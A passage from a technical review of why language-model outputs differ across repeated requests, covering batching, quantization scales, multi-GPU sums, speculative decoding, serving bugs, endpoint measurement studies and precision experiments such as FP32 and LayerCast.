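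On OpenAI's developer forum, an answer in the thread *A question on determinism* instead blamed floating-point rounding at near-ties. In another thread, *Why the API output is inconsistent*, a user considered that theory and expert routing the most credible. The user described a "race condition" between tokens from different requests, but competition for room in an expert doesn't depend on timing, since the same batch in the same order always results in the same dropped tokens.

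Later experiments show that outputs vary even in dense models, which have no experts, so competition for room in experts is not needed to explain variation. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to the dense model Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then repeated them at six requests per second. The two answers to a request were typically identical for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512, but once they diverged they rarely realigned.

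Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman test used an MoE model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, and all 1,000 answers were identical once the company had made the kernels batch-invariant. Those kernels fix the order of addition but do not increase an expert's capacity, so competition for expert capacity was not affecting the outputs in that stack. This was a demanding test because copies of the same prompt would be routed to the same experts and quickly overfill any expert with a tight limit.

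None of this shows how OpenAI served GPT-4 in 2023. Its engine may have had capacity limits, and the blogger may have been right about that system. But GPT-4's greater variation doesn't prove it, because near-ties between experts could also make an MoE model vary more than a dense one, even with no dropped tokens.

### One quantization scale for the whole batch

Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. Many providers quantize a model's weights once, before serving it. This changes the model slightly, but in the same way for every request. Some also quantize the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes for each token. Activations differ with every input, so the engine needs a rule for fitting them into the available range.

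INT8, a common format, has 256 levels, numbered 0 to 255. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Leak Your Data Across the Batch*, a security study of quantization, give the usual formulas. For a table of activations $X$, the engine computes a scale $\alpha$ and a zero point $\beta$, then converts each number $x$ to a level $q$:

$$\alpha = \frac{\max(X) - \min(X)}{255} \qquad \beta = -\text{round}\left(\frac{\min(X)}{\alpha}\right) \qquad q = \text{round}\left(\frac{x}{\alpha} + \beta\right)$$

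To recover an approximate value, the engine computes $\alpha(q - \beta)$. With static quantization, engineers choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in advance from sample data. With dynamic quantization, the engine computes them during each pass, either separately for each token or once for the whole table, which holds the activations of every request in the batch. The second option, called per-tensor quantization, lets one user's text affect another's numbers.

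Suppose the activations for Ana's request run from −1 to 1.55, and one of them is 0.333. When her request runs alone, the scale is 2.55 / 255 = 0.01 and the zero point is 100. The 0.333 becomes level 133, which converts back to 0.33. When Ben's request joins the batch, one of his activations is 9.2, so the range grows to 10.2, the scale grows to 0.04, and the zero point falls to 25. Ana's 0.333 now becomes level 33, which converts back to 0.32. The change of 0.01 is about five times the gap between neighboring BF16 numbers of that size. Another of her activations, 0.318, now also becomes level 33, although it had a different level from 0.333 when her request ran alone.

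If Ben had sent a different text of the same length, with no activation outside Ana's range, her numbers would not have changed. Per-tensor quantization is therefore an exception to the rule that other requests matter only through the shape of the computation. Batch-invariant kernels would not remove the effect, because they control the order of addition, and a maximum is the same in any order. To remove it, the engine has to compute a separate scale for each token or fix the scales in advance.

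Foerster and colleagues surveyed the settings of common engines. The table covers dynamic quantization of activations only.

| Software | Setting | Format | One scale for the whole batch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | `--quantization fp8` (online) | FP8 | Yes, by default |
| vLLM | Models prepared with llm-compressor | FP8 or INT8 | No |
| SGLang | `fp8dq-per_tensor` | FP8 | Yes, if the user selects it |
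| SGLang | `fp8dq-per_row`, `int8dq`, `w8a8_fp8`, `w8a8_int8` | FP8 or INT8 | No |
| ONNX Runtime | `quantize_dynamic()` | INT8 | Yes, by default |
| PyTorch | `PerTensor` observer | FP8 or INT8 | Yes, by default |
| DeepSpeed | ZeroQuant | INT8 | No |

For INT8, engines built for language models mostly use one scale per token, which is more accurate and can be faster on a GPU. The risk is mainly in vLLM's FP8 (8-bit floating-point) option, which a researcher can turn on with a single flag. NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM uses static scales by default, so it is not affected. A user of a commercial endpoint usually cannot tell which of these methods the provider uses.

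### The number of GPUs, the type of chip and the software version

A model that is too large or too slow for one GPU can run on several. With tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer and computes part of each sum, and the GPUs then add their partial results in an operation called all-reduce. A sum split across four GPUs can round differently from the same sum split across eight. If a provider runs one snapshot on both four-GPU and eight-GPU servers, the same prompt can get different logits even when it is the only request on either server.

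The method GPUs use to add their partial results can also change the output. In ring all-reduce, a common method, GPUs pass partial sums around a circle. To keep every GPU busy, they cut the data into pieces and start each piece at a different point, so they add one piece in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and another in the order 2, 3, 4, 1. Gond and colleagues note that the order for a token then depends on its position in the batch. With only two GPUs, the order makes no difference because $a + b$ and $b + a$ always round to the same number. Gond and colleagues recommend either a newer method built into NVIDIA's CUDA 13.0 software or a tree-shaped version with fixed settings. Both keep the order constant, but the tree version is slower than the ring.

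*IsoMoE* (2026) points out that different types of chip can round the intermediate results of the same multiplication differently. The paper is about machines that use two types of processor at once. Some engines do this to run a large MoE model on a small GPU, keeping some of the experts on the CPU. A token's result can then depend on whether its expert is on the GPU or the CPU.

A software update can have the same effect as new hardware. A new version of a kernel library may split sums differently. A compiler, which translates a model's operations into instructions for the chip, can change the precision of a step. Google's XLA compiler, for example, allows extra precision by default, so it may run operations in FP32 that the programmer wrote in BF16, which is more accurate but changes the logits.

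### How speculative decoding works

Speculative decoding changes the shape of the computation even for a single request. A small, fast draft model typically guesses the next two to eight tokens. The large model then processes all the guesses in one pass, which takes little longer than processing one, and picks its own token at each position.

Suppose the text so far is "Feynman was" and the draft model proposes "born in Brooklyn". The large model's top choices for the three tokens are "born", "in" and "Queens". At temperature zero, the engine keeps the first two proposed tokens and replaces the third with "Queens", and the draft model then proposes more. One pass of the large model has produced three tokens. With exact arithmetic, the text would be the same as without the draft model, because every token is the large model's top choice.

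When the temperature is above zero, the engine uses a different test. If the draft model gave its token a probability of $q$ and the large model gives it $p$, the engine keeps the token with probability $\min(1, p/q)$. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens that have a higher probability under the large model than under the draft model, in proportion to $p - q$. Each token then appears with exactly the probability that the large model gives it. But the engine uses random numbers differently from ordinary sampling, so the same seed can produce different text.

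In practice, checking several positions at once can produce different rounding from processing one token per pass, which is why answers diverged in the test by Khan and R. How the text is divided into passes also depends on how many of the draft model's guesses were correct, so a provider that replaces the draft model can change the rounding without changing the snapshot. A change in individual texts does not necessarily shift the results of safety tests.

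### Faults behind an unchanged model name

The effects described so far occur on servers that work as intended, but serving software can also have faults, which an outsider may first notice as unexplained variation. The best-documented case is in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Anthropic serves Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips, and aims for the same quality on all three, which is a weaker goal than identical text. In August and early September 2025, three faults degraded some answers while the model names stayed the same.

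From 5 August, one fault sent about 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version with a context window of one million tokens. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of requests. The routing was "sticky", so after one request reached the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during the affected period had at least one message misrouted. On Google's cloud, fewer than 0.0004 percent of requests were misrouted.

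Another fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to its TPU servers. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some users who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some of the code the model wrote contained obvious syntax errors.

The remaining fault did depend on batch size, and it had a longer history. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler had moved some operations to FP32, so different parts of the program could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when they rewrote the sampling code to fix the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a second bug.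 An operation called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most probable tokens, sometimes returned completely wrong results, "but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations".

The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. The company later switched to an exact version of the operation and accepted a small loss of speed. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, shows that the company added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September and closed the case on 17 September.

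Anthropic's routine evaluations had missed all three problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. User complaints prompted the investigation but were confusing, because each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. The company says that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and that these faults alone caused the problems users reported.

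Ordinary rounding swaps tokens to which the model assigned almost equal probability, so either text is a fair sample of what the model does. The TPU faults, however, could produce a very improbable token or remove one that led by a wide margin. If an endpoint returns log probabilities, a researcher can check the first token where two answers differ. A near-tie there is consistent with rounding, while a wide margin suggests a fault, a different configuration or different weights. However, a near-tie between experts can also cause a larger jump than rounding would in a dense model.

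Timing can also help distinguish a fault from rounding differences, because rounding differences come and go with the load, whereas a fault begins with a deployment and lasts until it is repaired. Sticky routing makes a fault harder to recognize from one account, because a researcher who sends 500 prompts in one session may reach a faulty server with nearly all of them or with none. Repeating the session on another day and through another cloud provider would improve the chance of noticing the fault.

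## Repeated queries to commercial endpoints

A user who cannot see a provider's servers can still measure how much a hosted model's answers vary by sending one prompt many times and comparing the results. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Mixtral-8x7B, using hosted services with the temperature set to zero and the seed fixed. Newer models have since replaced these five, so the figures are dated, but the paper's measures of agreement are still useful.

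The questions came from two multiple-choice benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU. The team picked four tasks at random from each, including navigation puzzles, humorous edits of band and film names, and college mathematics. Each task had between 100 and 282 questions. Every model answered every question ten times with a few solved examples in the prompt and ten times without. On some tasks, accuracy was 5 to 15 percentage points higher in the best of the ten runs than in the worst. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (Atıl, Aykent and colleagues, 2025), the version published at the Eval4NLP workshop, gives the same main figures.

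Accuracy can hide variation, because a model that gets one more question right and another wrong on a repeat run keeps the same score. The team also measured agreement in two ways. TARr@10 is the percentage of questions for which all ten raw texts match character for character. TARa@10 is the percentage for which the ten final answers match once a program has extracted them, so "The answer is a)" agrees with "a) is the answer". The table shows some of the results, in percent, for prompts that included examples.

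| Model and task | Same text ten times (TARr@10) | Same answer ten times (TARa@10) | Best possible accuracy | Worst possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, navigation | 46.0 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-4o, band and film names | 0 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 0 | 50.0 | 88.0 | 44.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 76.0 | 89.0 | 39.0 | 34.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college mathematics | 0 | 7.0 | 75.0 | 3.0 |

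The study's "gap of up to 70%" is the difference between the best possible and worst possible accuracy, shown in the last two columns. A question counts toward the best possible accuracy if at least one of the ten runs got it right, and toward the worst possible accuracy only if all ten did. Mixtral's 75 percent and 3 percent therefore combine all ten runs, and its median score across the runs was 31.5 percent. The gap means that 72 of the 100 questions received both right and wrong answers. Another 21 received wrong answers that varied between runs, and only 7 received the same answer every time.

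This gap also grows with the number of runs. A program that guessed among four options would get 94 percent of questions right at least once in ten tries and almost none right all ten times, so its gap would be about 94 points. Yet its accuracy on 100 questions would stay near 25 percent, and its best and worst runs would typically differ by about 13 points. Someone reading a benchmark score needs the difference in accuracy between runs, while someone studying individual answers needs the agreement rates.

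Agreement was lower for longer answers, as expected if each token is another chance to diverge. Temperature zero still removed most of the variation in a later test of another old model, GPT-4o mini. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeated calls to that model gave distinct outputs in about 24 percent of runs at temperature zero and 99 percent at temperature 0.7.

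### Token probabilities over repeated calls

Comparing texts misses any change too small to alter a token, but some endpoints also return the probabilities of the leading tokens, which show these smaller changes. AI Singapore's *Avoidable and Unavoidable Randomness in GPT-4o* describes a test from early 2025 in which the prompt told GPT-4o to flip a coin and return only "Heads" or "Tails". In ten calls at temperature zero, with the same seed and system fingerprint, the probability of "Heads" as the first token was 96.27 percent eight times, 85.19 percent once and 98.90 percent once. The model computes these probabilities before the software picks a token, so random sampling cannot explain the differences.

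A longer series of 10,000 calls gave 42 different probabilities for "Heads", from 85.19 to 98.90 percent. "Heads" was always by far the most likely word, so greedy decoding would have returned it every time, and someone who looked only at the text would have concluded that the endpoint was deterministic.

The article suggests that clusters of values might correspond to different experts in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, and argues that rounding is an unlikely cause because the same values recur so regularly. Neither argument is strong, because an MoE model chooses experts separately for each token and layer, so the number of values need not match the number of experts, and rounding to a coarse format would also produce recurring values.

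The published probabilities look like the result of such rounding. Converting them back into the gap between the logits of "Heads" and "T", the first token of "Tails", gives almost exactly 1.75, 2, 2.5, 2.75 and so on up to 4.5. These are all multiples of 0.25, the spacing of BF16 numbers between 32 and 64. The two logits may therefore have been BF16 numbers of that size, though the probabilities are not enough to confirm it. The gaps span 11 steps of 0.25, which is too many for a single rounding at the end of the computation, so some difference must have arisen earlier in the network and grown. A different choice of experts or a different type of GPU could cause this.

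GPT-3.5 Turbo varied too, with seven different values in ten calls, but all of them lay between 99.59 and 99.80 percent.

### Which settings current models accept

Many recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic no longer accept a temperature setting. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, therefore left the temperature unspecified for GPT-5 mini.

According to Google's documentation, cited in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026), its API ignores temperature from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward. A request for temperature zero still succeeds, so a researcher could report a setting that had no effect.

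Suzuki tested seven models in October 2026, each through its maker's API and through a cloud platform. Each of 70 prompts contained public documents about blood glucose meters and one requirement from official guidance. The model had to choose a label (satisfied, not satisfied or cannot determine), give a short reason and quote its evidence. Suzuki sent every prompt five times on each of two consecutive days, with temperature 0 and seed 0 wherever the service accepted them. The last two columns of the table, the first for the maker's API and the second for the cloud platform, show how many of the 70 prompts did not get the same answer all five times on the first day.

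| Model | Temperature 0 | Seed | Label changed | Any text changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Accepted | Not accepted | 4 / 0 | 31 / 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Rejected | Not accepted | 13 / 14 | 70 / 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Rejected | Not accepted | 11 / 10 | 70 / 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Rejected | Accepted | 6 / 10 | 70 / 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Rejected | Accepted | 14 / 18 | 70 / 70 |
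| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ignored | Accepted | 0 / 1 | 52 / 61 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ignored | Accepted | 0 / 0 | 14 / 11 |

Only the first row is evidence about temperature zero. The other models may have sampled their tokens at random, and an outsider cannot check whether a service that accepts a seed uses it. The quoted passages also varied more than the labels. Through Anthropic's API, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 prompts and cited different passages on 23.

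Suzuki also tested whether the models' hidden reasoning caused the variation. Eight of the 14 deployments (combinations of a model and a route) allowed less reasoning than the default, and at the lowest setting, the number of changed labels rose in seven of them. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's API, the number rose from 14 to 42.

Suzuki works for a company that sells software designed to give identical output, and the study is a preprint. But a control run supports the method. Each of the same prompts produced identical text in all ten runs on a server that Suzuki had set up for batch-invariant inference. Suzuki also cites a March 2026 preprint by Rover and colleagues, which tested five API providers at temperature zero. For the two models that were tested on every task, repeated outputs were identical only 22 percent of the time on average.

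Other tests suggest less variation, partly because they compare something coarser than text. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared the sequences of actions AI agents took in five runs on each of 20 questions. At temperature zero, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed one sequence per question, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 different sequences. GPT-5's average rose only slightly, to 1.6, at a requested temperature of 0.7, possibly because the endpoint ignored the setting.

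The same study had the opposite problem with Gemini 3 Pro. At a temperature of 0.7, more than 99 percent of runs were identical until the researchers also set top-p to 0.95, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens. Without that check, they would have reported that the model was very consistent, when the endpoint had not fully applied the requested temperature. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), a tool for finding which step made an agent fail, avoids relying on these settings by reporting how often a replayed action matches the original.

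### Why endpoint data cannot identify the cause

In the notation $y = F(x, B, v)$, an outsider knows the request $x$ and the answer $y$, but not the other requests in the batch $B$ or the hardware and software $v$. The outsider also has to trust that the weights haven't changed. If two answers to the same request differ, the cause could be the batch, a different type of GPU, a software update or new weights, and any of these can produce the same pair of answers.

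Users may not know the full input to the model, because some services add a hidden system prompt that includes the current date. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that such dates affect a model's results in evaluations, and that outputs were identical across runs when the date stayed fixed. Outputs that differ between Monday and Tuesday could therefore come from a changed input, without any change to the server.

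The weights behind a model name can also change. In release notes of 8 October 2026, which Suzuki cites, Google announced that it was deprecating Gemini 3.5 Flash and automatically routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Someone who missed the notice could mistake the effect of a new model for ordinary variation in outputs.

#### What an unchanged fingerprint rules out

If OpenAI changes the fingerprint whenever the weights, infrastructure or configuration change, two answers with the same fingerprint came from the same setup. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI does this. The fingerprint also does not cover the batch, which changes from moment to moment, and OpenAI does not explain whether two types of GPU can share a fingerprint.

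As the Mars example showed, the same fingerprint does not guarantee the same answer. In the OpenAI forum thread *Deterministic Results Impossible for GPT-4o*, a user made ten identical calls at temperature zero with a fixed seed and got five different responses, all with the same fingerprint. According to a reply in the thread, grouping calls by fingerprint doesn't help even when they are made within the same minute.

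A changed fingerprint doesn't necessarily mean a changed answer either. The 10,000 coin-flip calls that AI Singapore published came back with two fingerprints. Of the 42 distinct probabilities, 19 appeared under both fingerprints, and these accounted for 95 percent of calls. The two setups probably weren't identical, though, because one value occurred 384 times under one fingerprint and never in the 4,488 calls under the other. Different traffic could also explain this if the calls with each fingerprint came in separate periods.

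#### What repeats within an hour can show

Sending the same request at short intervals can narrow the list of causes. An update normally changes the setup once, so a single update cannot explain answers that switch back and forth throughout an hour.

| Pattern | Unlikely as the only cause | Causes that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers alternate throughout the hour | One update or one change of weights | Batch effects, caching, a mix of GPU types, a gradual rollout with old and new versions both in use |
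| One answer up to some minute, another afterwards | Batch effects under steady traffic | An update, new weights, a move to other machines, a sudden change in load |
| No variation within the hour, but a different answer the next day | Rapid changes in the batch, if the load was similar | An update, new weights, other hardware, a different load, a hidden date |

A few calls are not enough to tell these patterns apart. If two answers are equally likely on each call, the chance of seeing at most one switch in four calls is 50 percent, so random alternation would often look like an update. In twelve calls, the chance is 0.6 percent. These figures assume that calls are independent, but sticky routing would make them dependent.

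In Suzuki's results, which include the third pattern, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same label in all five runs on each day, but the label changed between the two days for one prompt through one route and two prompts through the other. In a follow-up with 49 shorter prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock gave identical text for every prompt on the first day. On the second day, about 24 percent of pairs of answers to the same prompt differed. A researcher who tested only on the first day would have concluded that the endpoint was deterministic. Five identical answers to any one prompt are also weak evidence of determinism, because a service that changed its answer on 45 percent of calls would still give five unchanged answers about one time in twenty.

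Interleaving is also useful for comparing two models or routes. If a researcher sends all the requests for one in the morning and all the requests for the other in the afternoon, a difference in load can look like a difference between them. Alternating the requests exposes both to the same changes over time. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with language models, took a looser precaution by running the compared methods on the same day. Suzuki tested Claude Haiku 4.5 through both routes during roughly the same 20 minutes, so the difference in the table, 31 changed texts against 2, did not come from testing at different times of day. It could still come from different hardware, software or traffic on the two services.

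Sometimes a service returns extra information that helps more than timing. Google's API reports whether a request reused stored results from an earlier prompt. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, Suzuki compared pairs of answers to the same prompt on the same day:

| Requests that reused stored results | Number of pairs | Pairs with different text |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 599 | 0.2% |
| One of the two | 498 | 99.8% |
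| Both | 303 | 44.9% |

Without caching, the model was almost perfectly repeatable even though the endpoint ignored temperature zero. A working seed would explain this repeatability. Outputs differed much more often when only one request used the cache, which is consistent with the fact that prefix caching can change the order of additions. This is only a correlation, because Suzuki did not control which requests used the cache. OpenAI's models also showed no such pattern.

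Stronger tests need a trusted copy of the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect a compromised server that hides stolen weights in ordinary answers. A verifier runs the same model with the same seed and scores how likely each token is, allowing for normal numerical variation. The paper reports that a closely related method can detect a model compressed to 4 bits almost without error from 300 tokens of output. It also describes tests that compare many answers from an API with many from a trusted copy. These tests can reveal a change in the distribution even if individual texts vary.

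Customers of a closed model have no copy of the weights to run themselves. They can compare this week's answers with last week's, but they can't tell from a shift whether the weights or the serving stack changed. With an open-weight model, a researcher can run the server and control the other variables. Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, and its outputs became deterministic. This shows that neither the weights nor GPUs in general make variation unavoidable. However, the move changed the hardware, software and traffic all at once, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the variation on the hosted service.

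## Controlled experiments on open-weight models

Researchers who run a model on their own machines can keep its weights and prompts fixed and change one serving condition at a time, so any difference in the output has a known cause. Yuan and colleagues did this in June 2025 with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The other two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answer more directly. The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer and the others up to 2,048.

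The team used five benchmarks: AIME'24 (30 problems from a competition for American high-school students), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They ran each model on each benchmark in twelve settings, which combined two GPU types (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They ran all twelve settings in BF16, FP16 and FP32 with greedy decoding.

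### Accuracy across twelve settings

The table shows how much the results on AIME'24 varied. The first three columns of figures give the standard deviation of the twelve accuracy scores, in percentage points. The last column gives the standard deviation of answer length in BF16, which the team computed for each problem and then averaged across problems.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | Answer length (tokens) |
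|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points is a little under three problems. In the six settings that used A100s, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 11, 13, 14, 14, 14 and 16 problems in BF16. The best and worst scores are almost 17 points apart, even though the weights, prompts and decoding method were the same. In FP32 the model solved 13 problems every time.

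Twelve scores are also a small sample for estimating a standard deviation. If they behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, the 95 percent interval around 9.15 runs from about 6.5 to 15.5, and the one around 5.74 from about 4.1 to 9.7. The results therefore don't establish that FP16 gives steadier scores than BF16 for this model, and for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B its scores were less steady. The evidence for FP32 is much stronger, because each of the four models had the same score in all twelve settings.

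The figures for the two non-reasoning models are low partly because the test is hard. With random sampling, Qwen2.5 solved about 11 percent of the AIME problems and Llama about 4 percent, so their scores had little room to fall. On MATH500, where they do much better, their standard deviations in BF16 were 0.83 and 0.94 points, not far below the reasoning models' 1.04 and 1.59.

Scores also varied far less than texts. On MATH500 in BF16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave at least two different texts for 99.6 percent of the problems. In FP16 the share was 86 percent, and the texts first differed at token 395 on average, compared with token 65 in BF16. Yet accuracy varied about as much in FP16 (1.12 points) as in BF16. A late difference can still change the final answer if thousands of tokens of reasoning follow it.

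### Why long reasoning is less stable

The 9,000-token difference in response length cited in the paper's abstract is the average standard deviation in the table's last column. A few very long answers could account for much of it. For example, if ten of the twelve answers to a problem stopped at 8,000 tokens and two ran to the limit of 32,768, the standard deviation would be about 9,600. Variation this large is a problem for research on shortening a model's reasoning, because an apparent saving of 2,000 tokens per answer may result only from running the method and the baseline on different numbers of GPUs.

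Long answers diverge more often because they contain more positions where a token can flip. This is hard to see in BF16, where nearly every answer diverges, but the FP32 results on the hard programming problems show it. The two reasoning models, which write longer answers, gave varying outputs on 24 and 30 percent of those problems, compared with 0 and 7 percent for the other two models.

Factors other than length also affect how often outputs differ. In FP32, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's texts differed on 17 percent of AIME problems, more than either reasoning model's, even though its answers were limited to 2,048 tokens. The number of near-ties between the two leading tokens also matters, and Yuan and colleagues found that the gap in probability between these tokens is often very small in reasoning models.

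### FP32 and LayerCast

According to Yuan and colleagues, running a model entirely in FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. They propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights of the model's linear layers in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one at a time, just before each multiplication. FP32 can represent every BF16 number exactly, so the conversion loses nothing, and the computation has the finer rounding of FP32.

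For a model with 7 billion parameters, the stored weights take about 14 gigabytes instead of 28. Total memory use fell by only 34 percent compared with full FP32, presumably because other data, such as the KV cache, stays in FP32. With LayerCast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 13 AIME problems in each of the six A100 settings, as it did in full FP32. Fewer than 3.4 percent of its answers diverged.

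Yuan and colleagues did not report how fast LayerCast runs, but Chu and colleagues timed it on an NVIDIA A6000 with batches of eight. It took between 2.3 and 4.7 times as long as BF16, depending on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the time rose from about 12 seconds to 56. Du and colleagues measured a much smaller increase for ordinary FP32, which took 38 percent more time on an A10G GPU. They converted the whole model once before running it, whereas LayerCast converts the weights again on every pass. The GPUs and workloads also differed, so the figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the conversions.

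FP32 makes flips rarer but does not rule them out. The order of addition still depends on the batch and the number of GPUs, but the results differ by much less, so only the closest near-ties flip. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no flips in FP32, but they tested only 32,640 positions, so the true rate could still be about one in 11,000. At that rate, around 60 percent of 10,000-token answers would diverge. Yuan and colleagues' results on hard programming problems confirm that FP32 answers do diverge when they are long enough.

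Using FP32 for more of a model does not always make its outputs more consistent. Du and colleagues found that TinyLlama's BF16 and FP16 answers matched on only 41 percent of prompts. They then recomputed the final layer, which produces the logits, in FP32 whenever the top two tokens were nearly tied. This raised agreement to 63 percent and took less than 4 percent more time. Extending FP32 to earlier layers as well lowered agreement to 44 percent. The gain from recomputing the final layer also disappeared with batches of eight or more.

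### Token probabilities and fixed random draws

A change in the output text shows only that at least one token differed. *Beyond Reproducibility*, from January 2026, measured the underlying changes in probability. It tested four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, in BF16, each on a single GPU. The tests covered three types of NVIDIA GPU and Huawei's Ascend 910. The researchers picked ten questions from MMLU and ran each one in batches with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other randomly chosen questions. They ran each configuration 50 times and compared the probabilities of the ten most probable tokens at each position, stopping at the first position where any run had chosen a different token.

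About 90 percent of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percent over the 50 runs, and roughly 1 percent varied by as much as 5 percent. The first figure is weak evidence of stable output, because most of the ten leading tokens at any position have a probability near zero and are very unlikely to be chosen. The largest shifts were in probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, on every model and GPU tested.

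The logits themselves varied by about the same amount at all probabilities. The difference comes from the softmax function. If one logit changes by a small amount $\Delta z$ and the others stay the same, the probability of that token changes by approximately

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta z$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. A logit change of 0.125, which is one rounding step for BF16 numbers between 16 and 32, moves a probability of 0.5 by about 3 percentage points but a probability of 0.99 by only 0.12 percentage points.

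The effect of this depends on the temperature. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, and a change in the batch moves the first to about 0.67. Greedy decoding still picks the first token. With random sampling and a fixed seed, however, any draw between 0.67 and 0.70 now selects the second token, which has a 3 percent chance of happening at this position. Over 50 similar positions, the chance that the texts diverge is 78 percent. A fixed seed is therefore an unreliable way to reproduce a sampled text, because the text can change even when the tokens aren't nearly tied.

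The random-sampling runs by Yuan and colleagues, at temperature 0.7, seem to show this effect. The researchers averaged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on AIME over 16 runs in each of six settings. In FP32 the average was 11.46 percent in all six, which suggests that they reused seeds across settings and got the same answers. In BF16 it ranged from 9.38 to 11.25 percent.

These shifts matter much less to someone who wants only an average over many runs. With 64 runs per setting, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average accuracy had a standard deviation across settings of 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32. Sampling noise can easily make the FP32 figure the larger of the two. Yuan and colleagues recommend more runs when using 16-bit formats, but this result provides no evidence that BF16 needed them.

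The studies of batch size measured different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. *Beyond Reproducibility* changed the other prompts in a batch of a given size and found that probabilities varied more in larger batches. Yuan and colleagues changed the type and number of GPUs at a given batch size and found that probabilities varied less in larger batches. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared a batch with a single request and found almost no effect. These findings don't support a general rule that small or large batches are safer.

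### How often batching flips a token

Chu and colleagues measured how often a model in a batch chose a different token from a reference run whose arithmetic did not depend on the batch. They counted only positions before the first difference in each answer. The table gives the percentage of positions where the token differed in BF16. MATH500 and GSM8K contain math problems, and HumanEval contains programming problems.

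| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| GSM8K | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| HumanEval | 1.09 | 1.27 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The rates don't rise or fall consistently with model size. The reasoning model flipped more often than the others on both mathematics benchmarks, which fits the finding that its most likely tokens often have similar probabilities. Most of these batches contained copies of a single prompt, which is unrealistic, but mixing prompts made little difference. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, the rate was 0.53 percent with mixed prompts and 0.48 percent with copies.

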